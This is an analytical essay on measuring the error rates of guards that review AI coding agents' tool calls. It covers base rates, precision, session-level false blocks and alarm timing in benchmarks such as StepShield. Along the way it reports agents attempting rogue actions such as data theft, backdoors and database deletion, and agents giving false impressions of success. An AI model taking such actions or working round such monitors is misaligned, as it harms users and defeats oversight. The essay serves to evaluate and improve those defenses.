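Computer security researchers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. Intrusion detection systems search logs and network traffic for signs of a break-in, and nearly everything they examine is ordinary activity. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) showed that even a small false alarm rate can therefore make most alarms false. He had presented an earlier version of the argument in 1999.

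Axelsson begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is the failure to account for the disease's rarity.

He then imagines a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 0.002%. A detector that flagged every intrusion record and one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. With a more realistic TPR of 70%, precision would be 58%. But with an FPR of 0.1%, precision would be about 2% even if the detector missed nothing. If the records were grouped in tens, there would be 100,000 groups a day, and an FPR of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms a day against at most two true alarms.

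Axelsson concluded that a detector's performance is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognizes intrusions. In the published tests he reviewed, the best detectors came close to his requirement of one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, but several had FPRs ten to a thousand times higher. He also doubted some of the low rates. In a large test sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the organizers had introduced new attacks but apparently kept the same kind of ordinary traffic, so the detectors weren't tested on unfamiliar harmless activity. Developers could similarly underestimate a guard's FPR if they measured it on the kinds of work they had tuned the guard on.

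A low base rate also makes a guard look more effective than it is when judged by the share of allowed actions that are harmless. At a base rate of 0.1%, that share is 99.98% for auto mode, but it would be 99.9% if auto mode allowed everything. Counts show the difference more clearly, since auto mode lets through 17 harmful actions per 100,000 actions instead of 100.

Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field had forgotten the argument. He calculated what a typical published error rate would mean for a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day (a 2011 volume), or about 120 million packets an hour. If 0.37% of those packets produce false alarms, there are about 442,700 false alarms an hour. An analyst can examine about 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need 36,892 analysts.

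Erbacher's false positive rate (FPR) of 0.37% is almost the same as auto mode's 0.4%, but the workloads are not comparable. A coding agent that makes 500 judged calls a day would get about two false blocks. The number of false alarms depends on call volume, which precision does not measure, so a team needs both precision and the number of false alarms to know what an FPR will mean in practice.

Erbacher also found that researchers use the term "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some mean the FPR, others the share of alarms that are false, and others the share of attacks missed. For auto mode at a base rate of 0.1%, these would be 0.4%, 83% and 17%, respectively. Readers can't interpret a vendor's "false alarm rate" unless the vendor specifies which quantity it measured.

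### A test in which 8.1% of runs go wrong

Few evaluations of agent guards report precision at any base rate other than that of their own test set. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. Its benchmark has 9,429 generated trajectories, which are records of a coding agent's whole run. Some contain a rogue step, such as stealing data or installing a back door. The guards it tests include GPT-4.1-mini, a language model that judges each step in context, and a set of 847 text patterns that match suspicious code.

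Felicia and colleagues measured both guards on 108 rogue trajectories and 108 clean ones. The model caught 95.4% of the rogue trajectories and flagged 5.6% of the clean ones. The patterns caught 86.1% of the rogue trajectories and flagged 77.8% of the clean ones. To estimate precision in use, they combined these rates with a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue trajectories in their larger test set (639 of 7,935). I extend the calculation to two other base rates below.

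 The same calculation works for any other mix:

| Guard | Precision when half are rogue | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 94% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Pattern rules | 53% | 8.9% | 0.1% |

The rules' precision of 8.1% is barely higher than the base rate, and their likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so an alarm from them is almost no evidence that a trajectory is harmful. A large set of rules can easily perform this badly even if each rule is precise. If the 847 patterns matched independently and each matched only 0.18% of clean trajectories, 78% of clean trajectories would set off at least one. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives a similar example in which a system checks people for 1,000 attributes, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time, and flags anyone with 15 or more matches. In a city of a million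 innocent people, it would flag about 226.

The model's 60% precision depends heavily on the 8.1% base rate, which Felicia and colleagues chose when they assembled the test set. They call it realistic, and conservative compared with failure rates of 23.9% and higher in other work. But two of the sources they cite, ToolEmu and AgentHarm, are tests designed to bring out risky or harmful behavior, so their rates don't describe ordinary use. Felicia and colleagues also say they generated their trajectories partly because real rogue events are too rare to analyze statistically. If one run in a thousand went wrong and the model's error rates stayed the same, about 59 of every 60 alarms would be false.

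The 1.7% may be too pessimistic, though. Each clean trajectory in the 216 has the same task as a rogue one, and ordinary work is probably easier to distinguish from sabotage. The formula adjusts for the number of harmless cases but not for their difficulty. All these figures also count whole trajectories, so they can't be compared with auto mode's precision per tool call.

### How often deployed agents attempt harmful actions

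The obvious remedy is to use the real base rate, but the published figures from 2025 and 2026 count other things.

The closest figure is from Anthropic, which examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm as serious as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm, without an explicit request from the user, in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. However, these are percentages of sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. Anthropic doesn't give the share of all sessions that the pipeline flags. If it were 1%, the 6.3% would correspond to 0.063% of all manually approved sessions, plus any harmful ones the pipeline missed. The auto mode figure also probably leaves out attempts that the classifier blocked, which a base rate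 should include.

Other studies of real use define failure more broadly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarizes work by Tang and colleagues, who studied 20,574 sessions in 1,639 code repositories and counted the times a developer corrected, rejected or overrode the agent. That count includes many harmless actions, such as writing a function badly, and can miss harmful ones that the developer never noticed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counts sessions in which the agent gave a false impression of success, and describes them as rare but not negligible. An agent can give that impression without making a harmful tool call.

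Tests have produced much higher figures. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that Levy and colleagues found in 2025 that web agents broke a written safety policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully. The agents were managing repositories and online shops, and the figure is a percentage of successful tasks, each of which can contain many actions.

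Anthropic measured the 83% TPR on 52 real overeager actions that employees had denied or someone had flagged afterwards. These are the right kind of event for estimating a base rate, but Anthropic doesn't report how many tool calls the same employees' agents made over the same period. Even a company that runs the model may be unable to count sessions. In a separate study of agent use, Anthropic noted that it can't reliably tell which requests to its public API belong to the same session.

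The base rate also varies between teams. Suppose 99 teams in a company have a base rate of 0.01% and one team, which works on production databases, has a base rate of 1%. If every team has the same guard and the same volume of calls, about 2% of alarms are real for the 99 teams and about 68% are real for the database team. The company-wide precision is about 4%, which is roughly twice the figure for the 99 teams and far below the figure for the database team.

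### Estimating the base rate from alarms

A team that has no labels for its own traffic does know how often its guard raises an alarm. Every alarm is either real or false, so the alarm rate is π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR. Solving for π gives

π = (alarm rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction works well when the alarm rate is far above the FPR. If a guard with auto mode's error rates flags 2% of actions, the estimated share of harmful actions is 1.9%, and it stays between 1.9% and 2.0% if the true FPR is anywhere from 0.35% to 0.45%.

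When the event is rare, the flag rate and the FPR in the numerator are almost equal, which makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the same guard flags 48 of 10,000 actions, or 0.48%. The estimated base rate is then 0.08 / 82.6, or about 0.1%. But it would be 0.16% if the true FPR were 0.35%, and 0.04% if it were 0.45%. An FPR above 0.48% would make the estimate negative. An error in the TPR matters much less, since a TPR of 70% would change the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%. Another 10,000 actions from the same source could easily produce 41 or 55 alarms by chance, which would put the estimate at 0.01% or 0.18%. More data would reduce the effect of chance but wouldn't correct a wrong FPR.

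OpenAI's illustrative snapshot shows how sensitive this estimate of the base rate is to small changes. Auto-review denied 7 of 720 actions, or 0.97%. Trębacz and colleagues don't report a false positive rate. If we use the 0.9% of user-approved requests that the reviewer denied in its place, along with the reviewer's true positive rate of 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions, the estimated base rate among reviewed actions is 0.08%. With six denials instead of seven, the estimate would be negative.

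Measuring the FPR can also be circular. A team might run the guard on ordinary traffic, assume none of it is harmful, and count every alarm as false. The measured FPR then equals the alarm rate, so the formula gives a base rate of zero however many of the actions were harmful.

The share of sessions with at least one alarm is also hard to interpret, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of calls judged. With an FPR of 0.4%, a session in which the guard judges 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, have included a denial since mid-May, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work", but false blocks alone could produce that percentage.

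The base rate π can't exceed the alarm rate divided by the TPR, even if every alarm is real. If Anthropic's 10,000 calls were an unfiltered sample, at most about 0.5% of them were harmful, so the 1% row in the first table would be too high for Anthropic's own traffic. This limit holds only if the TPR is right for the harmful actions that actually occur. With the TPR of about 30% that Ji and colleagues measured on ambiguous tasks, the limit would rise to 1.3%.

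Reviewing the alarms is a better way to estimate the number of harmful actions because the calculation doesn't use the FPR, where a small error could greatly distort the result. If reviewers confirm 8 of the 48 alarms and the guard catches 83% of harmful actions, there were about 10 harmful actions (8 / 0.83) in the 10,000. The estimate still depends on the TPR and is based on only eight confirmed cases.

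### Whether low precision makes a guard useless

A guard whose alarms are 98% false might not be worth running. In its account of an automated code reviewer, a model that comments on proposed software changes, OpenAI argues that users bypass a noisy defense even if it is technically good. OpenAI therefore accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer mistaken comments.

But a developer has to read each of a code reviewer's comments, whereas a false block in auto mode usually just makes the agent retry once. At a base rate of 0.01%, auto mode makes about 48 false blocks for each harmful action it stops. If the agent takes 10 seconds to work around each one, it spends about 8 minutes on false blocks for each harmful action stopped. That delay is worth accepting if the harmful action would have deleted a production database. Anthropic notes that a 0.4% false positive rate would be a serious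 problem in long tasks if every false positive ended the session.

A low-precision alarm can still be strong evidence. At that base rate, an alarm from auto mode raises the chance that an action is harmful from 0.01% to 2%, a two-hundredfold increase. That easily justifies a slower check that uses more resources, but not shutting down the agent. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* looks for a similar intermediate response in network security.

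The paper analyzes policies that set how long to wait before responding to a signal. When intruders are rare, responding to every signal wastes effort on false alarms, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless.

Low precision is tolerable only when false alarms do little harm, and that varies with the setting. When Claude Code runs unattended, auto mode ends the process after twenty blocks because there is nobody to prompt. At an FPR of 0.4%, a run of 5,000 harmless judged calls would produce twenty false blocks on average, enough to end the process. Erbacher similarly complains that people in intrusion detection often argue that analysts can dismiss most false alarms at a glance but never test whether they can. A team that accepts 48 false blocks per catch should measure how long the agent takes to recover from a false block and how often it gives up on the task instead.

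## From single tool calls to whole sessions

Error rates for guards usually describe single tool calls, but one user session can contain hundreds of calls. A false positive rate that looks negligible per call can therefore disrupt a large share of sessions.

### How errors add up

Suppose a guard judges n harmless calls in a session, and one false block makes another neither more nor less likely. The guard allows each call with probability 1 − FPR, and all n of them with probability (1 − FPR)^n. The chance of at least one false block is therefore

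1 − (1 − FPR)^n.

| FPR per judged call | 50 calls | 100 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 87% |

The middle row uses auto mode's reported FPR. To keep the chance of a false block in a 200-call session down to 5%, a guard would need an FPR of about 0.026%, or one false block in 3,900 harmless calls.

Misses add up too, but their effect depends on whether one missed call is enough to cause the harm. Suppose an agent proposes three harmful calls. If any one of them would do the damage, a guard with a TPR of 83% lets at least one through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). If the damage requires all three, as when the agent has to find a password, copy it into a file and upload the file, the guard misses all of them only 0.5% of the time (0.17³). Both figures assume independent errors. A classifier that makes an error about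 what the user authorized will probably make the same error on the next call, so the 43% is too high and the 0.5% too low.

### Why false blocks cluster

False blocks aren't independent either. If an engineer uploads files to a company storage bucket that nobody has listed as trusted, the classifier may block every upload. Anthropic's configuration guide says that repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier is missing context. An engineer who has the same guard but only runs tests in one repository might rarely see a false block.

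Clustering leaves the average number of false blocks unchanged but concentrates them in fewer sessions. Suppose 90% of sessions have an FPR of 0.1% and the other 10%, which use unlisted infrastructure, have an FPR of 3.1%. The average is still 0.4%. If each session has 100 judged calls, 18% of sessions have at least one false block, compared with 33% if every session had the average rate. Nearly all the sessions that use unlisted infrastructure have at least one, and they average about three.

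A guard's false-alarm rate per call can be a poor predictor of its rate for whole runs, even when both are measured on the same set of calls. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested guards that enforce a company's rules, such as a limit on the size of a transfer. They reported the share of compliant calls that each guard flagged and the share of harmless episodes (runs of the agent on one request) in which the guard blocked at least one call.

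| Guard | Compliant calls flagged | Harmless episodes with a block |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 2.43% | 2.80% (15 of 535) |
| Clef-Flash | 4.69% | 12.15% (65 of 535) |

Clef-Flash's per-call rate was about twice PolicyGuard-4B's, but it disrupted more than four times as many episodes. PolicyGuard-4B may have made several of its errors in the same episodes. It may also have flagged compliant calls in episodes that contained a violation elsewhere, which would raise its per-call rate but not its episode rate. The published rates don't distinguish between these explanations, so a team that wants to know how many sessions a guard will disrupt has to count the disrupted sessions directly.

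### Which actions the rate counts

The 7 denials in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot were about 1% of the 720 reviewed actions but 0.07% of all 10,000 actions. The approval rates were therefore 99.0% and 99.93%. Trębacz and colleagues include both kinds of rate in their usability results.

The 99.93% mostly reflects how much of the work fits inside the sandbox. If the reviewer had denied all 720 requests, the approval rate over all actions would still have been 92.8%.

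The 99.0% approval rate also depends on the sandbox, but in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation advises teams whose reviewer sees too many mundane requests to adjust the sandbox first, for example by letting the agent write to a scratch folder. If this removed 360 routine requests from review and left 360, the same 7 denials would bring the approval rate down to 98.1%.

For the user, the number of interruptions matters more than either rate. Under manual approval, the 720 requests would have stopped the agent 720 times. Auto-review stopped it 3 times, a 240-fold reduction. Trębacz and colleagues report a reduction of roughly 200-fold in OpenAI's internal use. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Anthropic's Claude works 9 times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. These figures don't show which company's guard interrupts less,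 because OpenAI's count stops, Anthropic's measures working time, and the baselines differ.

An allowlist, a list of actions that run without review, changes the denominator as a sandbox does. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 tool calls behind auto mode's 0.4% FPR were on the allowlist or were edits that skip the classifier. That FPR amounts to about 40 false blocks. If 6,000 of the calls skipped the classifier, those 40 blocks would be 1% of the 4,000 it judged.

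This uncertainty affects any estimate for a session. With 100 judged calls, the chance of a false block would be 33% in the first case and 63% in the second. If the classifier judges only 40 of a session's 100 calls, a 1% FPR also gives a 33% chance. The FPR and the number of calls must therefore refer to the same set of actions.

Ji and colleagues' test of auto mode shows how large the difference can be. A besthub.dev summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that auto mode blocked 22 harmless actions, which is 19.8% of all 111 harmless actions in the test but 31.9% of the 69 that reached the classifier.

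A team can also change the denominator with a setting. Auto mode normally lets a user's narrow rules approve a command such as "npm test", which runs a project's tests, without sending it to the classifier. An optional setting sends every shell command to the classifier instead. The FPR per judged call would probably fall, because many of the added commands are easy to judge, but the classifier would have more opportunities to block something by mistake. Claude Code's Code Mode reduces the number of judged calls. The agent writes code that makes several tool calls, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier reviews that code once and doesn't review the calls inside it.

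Another problem with per-session rates is that sessions vary in length. In a customer story for Anthropic, Vorwerck reports that one team's own analysis found a denial in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. The story doesn't give the number of judged calls per session or say whether anyone checked that the denials were correct. One Gusto engineer describes working in twenty-minute bursts, while an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The same per-call rates would produce very different shares of sessions with a denial at the two companies. Gusto could also lower its 10% by splitting long sessions into short ones, even if the number of denials stayed the same.

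The Gusto engineer says the classifier was right when it stopped him. That is evidence about his own sessions, but it doesn't show how many denials across the company were correct. Gusto would have to review a sample of them to find out.

### When repeated blocks reach a limit

False alarms alone might trigger auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic describes this limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user wouldn't want.

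If errors are independent and the FPR is 0.4%, the chance that the guard blocks three particular harmless calls in a row is 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. A session with 200 judged calls has 198 places where such a run could start, so about one session in 80,000 would reach the limit.

However, an agent often responds to a false block by trying another route to the same goal, and the classifier may block that for the same reason. If the chance of a false block were 30% immediately after another one, and the overall rate were still 0.4%, about 5% of 200-call sessions would have three false blocks in a row. The 30% is hypothetical, but the share of sessions with three in a row depends heavily on how much the errors cluster.

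The chance of reaching the limit of twenty depends more on the length of the session. With independent errors at the same FPR, it is negligible in 1,000 judged calls, about 0.3% in 2,500 and 53% in 5,000. Clustered errors can trigger the limit much sooner. An agent that has to upload twenty files to an unlisted storage bucket could reach it after only twenty attempts, if it gets past the limit of three.

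According to Anthropic's current documentation, both limits apply and users can't change them. The total accumulates over the session and resets only when it reaches twenty. In an interactive session, approving the action in the resulting prompt turns auto mode back on.

In March 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code would end an unattended run that reached either limit. According to the current documentation, if the run has no way to ask for permission, Claude Code now refuses the action but lets the agent keep working. Twenty false blocks therefore no longer end an overnight job, although the job may finish with parts missing. The limits also no longer stop an agent that repeatedly attempts something harmful, so the classifier has to catch each attempt.

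Codex has a similar limit but counts denials differently. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Older denials drop out of the count, so a long run doesn't reach the limit by accumulating occasional errors. If Auto-review wrongly denied 0.9% of harmless requests, 50 reviews would contain about 0.45 false denials on average, and ten false denials would be almost impossible unless the errors clustered.

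A run of blocks is therefore good evidence of a systematic problem, but it doesn't show what the problem is. Three blocks in a row can come from an agent that keeps trying to delete a database or from a classifier that doesn't recognize the company's test database.

### Credit for an alarm at the wrong time

Many tests score a guard once per trajectory. *DreamGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for language-model agents, counts an unsafe trajectory as caught if the guard intervenes at any step before the end. *AgentDoG* (2026) uses a similar rule for ShieldGemma, a guard that can't read a long trajectory all at once. The paper splits the trajectory into exchanges and labels the whole trajectory unsafe if ShieldGemma flags any of them.

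Suppose an agent reads a harmless configuration file at step 3 and uploads the company's passwords at step 8. A guard flags step 3 and allows step 8. This counts as one false alarm and one miss when scored by step, but as a correct detection when scored by trajectory.

False alarms can account for much of this undeserved credit. A guard that flagged 5% of steps at random would flag 64% of 20-step trajectories, so its trajectory-level recall would be 64% even though it couldn't recognize harm. It would also flag 64% of clean trajectories of the same length, so readers can detect the problem if the test reports both rates.

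One of Auto-review's published results is scored this way. Trębacz and colleagues report a recall of 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, counting a trajectory as caught if the reviewer would reject at least one action in it. They don't report how often it would reject something in comparable clean trajectories. If the reviewer had an independent 0.9% chance of wrongly rejecting each harmless action, a trajectory with 20 of them would have a 17% chance of at least one false rejection. That can't account for most of the 96.1%, but some trajectories could be counted as caught even though the reviewer missed the harmful action.

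*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends reporting results both by step and by episode. Results by step show where violations happen and which tools cause them. Results by episode show how often a run contains at least one violation, which an average over thousands of mostly safe steps can hide.

### How StepShield measures timing

The StepShield benchmark, whose error rates appeared in the discussion of precision, also measures when a guard raises an alarm. Felicia and colleagues started with 127 incident patterns from their own experience with deployed agents and from public databases of attacks and AI failures. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3 generate matched pairs of trajectories, each 3 to 20 steps long. In the clean version the agent completes the task faithfully, and in the rogue version it departs from the task at a labeled step. The violations include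 stealing data, adding back doors, deleting databases and mining cryptocurrency.

A separate model then classified each trajectory and looked for the first rogue step. Four authors reviewed the cases where the model disagreed with the label, along with a fifth of the rest. They agreed closely on the first rogue step, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

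The main comparison uses the 108 rogue and 108 clean trajectories behind the earlier precision figures. Felicia and colleagues generated these from incident patterns they hadn't used in developing the guards, and held them out from the rest of the 9,429 trajectories. Each guard receives a trajectory one step at a time and judges each action before it runs. Only its first flag counts toward the result.

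The early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue trajectories in which the first flag comes at the first rogue step or up to three steps later. If the agent goes rogue at step 8, a first flag at any step from 8 to 11 counts. A first flag at step 3 doesn't count because nothing has gone wrong yet, and a first flag at step 12 is too late.

The intervention gap is the average number of steps from the first rogue step to the first flag, again only for rogue trajectories that the guard flagged. A flag at step 10 in this example has a gap of +2, and a flag at step 3 has a gap of −5. A negative average means the guard tends to flag trajectories before the first rogue step. Early and late flags can cancel out, so a gap near zero doesn't by itself show good timing.

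| Guard | Rogue trajectories flagged | Clean trajectories flagged | Early intervention rate | Average gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
| Pattern rules, then language model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |
| 847 pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| 23 categories of behavioral constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |

The pattern rules flagged 93 of the 108 rogue trajectories, but only about 21 of those flags came within the window. Felicia and colleagues calculate that flagging every trajectory at a random step would give an early intervention rate of 0.24, so the rules' timing was no better than chance. Most of the rules' flags were matches on harmless code that happened to come before a violation. The rules flagged about 19% of all 108 rogue trajectories in time, compared with 85% for the language model.

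The combined guard can still have this problem, even though its second check is better. It applies the pattern rules to every step first and calls the language model only when the rules' confidence is in a middle range. When the rules confidently flag a harmless step, the guard doesn't call the language model, so the mistake isn't corrected.

Felicia and colleagues are right in principle that accuracy, recall and F1 can't reveal the difference in timing. A guard that flags every rogue trajectory at the first violation and a guard that flags every one at the last step both have perfect recall, but only the first prevents much harm. In their own results, though, accuracy puts the four guards in the same order as the early intervention rate does, and the rules' 77.8% false positive rate already shows that they are unusable. The timing measure adds an explanation for the rules' high recall.

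Felicia and colleagues' error rates did not hold on a larger set of 1,278 paired trajectories. The pattern rules flagged only 18.6% of clean trajectories in this set and the language model flagged 36.4%, the reverse of their order on the held-out set. The model's recall was 62%, compared with 95.4% on the held-out set. At a base rate of 8.1%, these rates would reduce its precision from 60% to about 13%. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger set's clean trajectories, which were generated from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns and so were unusually easy for the rules and hard for the model. The model still had better timing, with an early intervention rate of 0.59 against 0.26 for the rules. The timing comparison is therefore more robust than either guard's FPR, although both sets consist of short, generated runs.

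The three-step window is also generous for an action guard. It suits a monitor that alerts a person, who needs time to react. But a guard that allows a database deletion and flags the next command has failed. On the larger set, shortening the window from three steps to one reduced the language model's early intervention rate from 0.59 to 0.34, so many of its flags came at least two steps after the first violation. A stricter test would count only flags on the harmful call itself.

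However, counting only the first flag can be too harsh. If a false alarm ends the run, the guard never checks the later violation. But auto mode usually lets the agent continue after a block, so a guard that wrongly blocks step 3 can still correctly block step 8. StepShield would count only the wrong block at step 3.

Shang and colleagues' definition has a different bias. They count an attack as successful if a violating call executes before the guard has blocked anything in the episode. The guard rightly gets no credit for an alarm raised after the violation. But a false block on an earlier, compliant call prevents the attack from counting as a success, even if the guard would have allowed the violation.

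An alarm before the labeled violation can be useful if the earlier turns contain evidence of what is coming. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), which studies conversations in which risk builds up over several turns, measures how many turns remain before the labeled onset when the guard's score first crosses the threshold. An early alarm that would get no credit in StepShield can count there as a useful warning. For example, an agent that searches for credentials it doesn't need and later uploads them has arguably gone wrong at the search, but if the label puts the onset at the upload, a good alarm at the search would be counted as premature. StepShield's rogue trajectories are supposed to contain no detectable violation before the labeled step, so early flags on them are more clearly false.

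## Estimating error rates from few harmful examples

Measuring a guard's TPR requires actions known to be harmful, and ordinary work produces very few. At a base rate of 0.1%, a team would have to review 100,000 tool calls to find about 100 harmful ones. Developers therefore test guards on small collections of real incidents, on synthetic cases, or on attacks that a red team (a group hired to attack the system) designs to get past the guard.

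### Auto mode's three test sets

Anthropic tested auto mode on one set of ordinary actions and two sets of harmful ones:

| Test set | Actions | Rate measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by employees' agents | 10,000 | FPR | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | FNR | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data exfiltration | 1,000 | FNR | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The overeager set is small because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it.

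The synthetic set is about 20 times larger, but it covers only one kind of harm, which auto mode catches more easily. Pooling the two sets would give an FNR of about 6%, because 95% of the cases would be synthetic. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it is based on what agents have actually done.

Even the real incidents are a selective sample, because they include only overeager actions that someone noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions that people miss, its TPR on all overeager actions is lower than 83%.

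### How far the 17% could be off

The 17% probably stands for nine misses in 52 actions, which is 17.3%. Another 52 actions from the same source might have produced six or thirteen misses. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. If a team repeated the sampling many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

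Wilson's method includes every true rate for which the observed count is within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected count. If auto mode's true FNR were 29.7%, 52 actions would produce 15.4 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so nine misses would be just close enough. If the true FNR were 9.4%, the average would be 4.9 and the standard deviation 2.1, and nine would again be just close enough. The interval is therefore about 9% to 30%. In general, its two ends are

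(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96.

For 40 alarms in 10,000 harmless calls, the same formula gives an FPR of 0.29% to 0.54%. This interval is much narrower in percentage points, but its upper end is still almost twice its lower end, because that ratio depends mainly on the number of alarms and much less on the number of calls.

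The uncertainty about the FNR matters most to a team that wants to know how many harmful actions will get through. At a base rate of 0.1%, auto mode would miss between 9 and 30 of the 100 harmful actions in every 100,000. Over that range, its precision would fall only from 19% to 15%. The interval for the FPR is narrower but affects precision more, which could be anywhere from 13% to 22%.

Estimating an FNR of 17% to within five percentage points takes about 220 harmful actions, which means reviewing about 220,000 calls at that base rate. Comparing guards is harder. If one guard really catches 83% of harmful actions and another 90%, a team that tests them on separate sets needs about 370 harmful actions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both guards on the same actions usually takes fewer, because the team can compare their verdicts case by case.

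The first stage's FNR of 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses in 52, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs of the classifier. Averaging reduces the effect of the classifier's own randomness, but not the uncertainty about how it would do on a different set of 52 actions. The formula also assumes that the actions are independent. If ten of the 52 were versions of the same unwanted force-push, the set would contain less information than 52 independent actions.

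### When a test finds no errors

Some guards make no errors of one kind in their published tests. The guard in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) searches each tool call's arguments for 22 suspicious patterns. It blocked all 48 attacks in its test. The guard in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) combines fixed rules, classifiers and a language model. In its default configuration, it blocked none of 50 legitimate actions.

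The rule of three gives an upper limit on the true error rate after a perfect result. If the true rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Aegis's FNR could therefore be as high as 3/48, or about 6%, and Parallax's FPR could be as high as 3/50, also 6%. The limits are much weaker for small subsets of a test. Only two of Aegis's 48 attacks tried to exfiltrate data, and a guard that missed three-quarters of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of blocking both.

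| Result | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, 9 of 52 overeager actions missed | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Auto mode, 57 of 1,000 exfiltration attempts missed | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |
| Auto mode, 40 of 10,000 ordinary calls flagged | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Aegis, 0 of 48 attacks missed | 0% | up to 6% |
| Aegis, 6 of 500 harmless calls flagged | 1.2% | 0.6% to 2.6% |
| Parallax, 3 of 280 attacks missed | 1.1% | 0.4% to 3.1% |
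| Parallax, 0 of 50 legitimate actions flagged | 0% | up to 6% |

Parallax seems to have fewer false alarms than Aegis, but its test was a tenth the size of Aegis's. A guard with a false positive rate of 1.2% would have a 55% chance of raising no false alarms on 50 harmless actions.

Another run of the same test might not be perfect either. In its strictest configuration, Parallax blocked 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. Fokou attributes four of these blocks to the language model, whose verdicts vary between runs, and notes that these four commands follow the same path in the default configuration. The default configuration could therefore block some of them in another run. If it blocked all four, its FPR would be 8%.

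These calculations account only for sampling error, so they don't cover harmful actions of a different kind. Yuan and colleagues took their attacks from published lists of techniques and earlier benchmarks, where someone building a guard would also look for patterns to include. The 6% limit applies to further attacks of that sort, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Its false alarm rate also depends on the workload. All six false alarms were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, so a team whose agents write many such queries would have a higher FPR than 1.2%.

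### How many harmless calls a claim of 0.1% needs

At a base rate of 0.1%, a guard needs an FPR of about 0.1% or less for half of its alarms to be real. By the rule of three, a developer who wants to show that the FPR is below 0.1% needs 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 harmless calls without a single false alarm. Each false alarm raises the number required:

| False alarms in the test | Harmless calls needed |
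|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

The last four rows use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. With 10,000 calls, for instance, a developer can make the claim if there are at most four false alarms.

A test of 3,000 calls is a poor plan, though, because a good guard would usually fail it. If the true FPR were 0.05%, half the limit, the guard would get through 3,000 calls without a false alarm only 22% of the time. A test of 20,000 calls would allow up to 12 false alarms, and the same guard would pass about 79% of the time.

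A company whose agents make 20,000 ordinary calls in a day can easily collect that many, but some of them may be harmful. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 20 would be harmful, and a guard with auto mode's TPR would flag about 17. If the developer counted those correct alarms as false, the guard would fail even if it had raised no false alarms. Someone therefore has to review the alarms. Reviewing only the alarms is enough to estimate the FPR, since the few harmful calls that the guard allowed hardly change the denominator.

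The calls should also come from many users and projects. False alarms cluster, so 20,000 calls from one repository can produce none or dozens of them.

### Testing on cases the developer has already used

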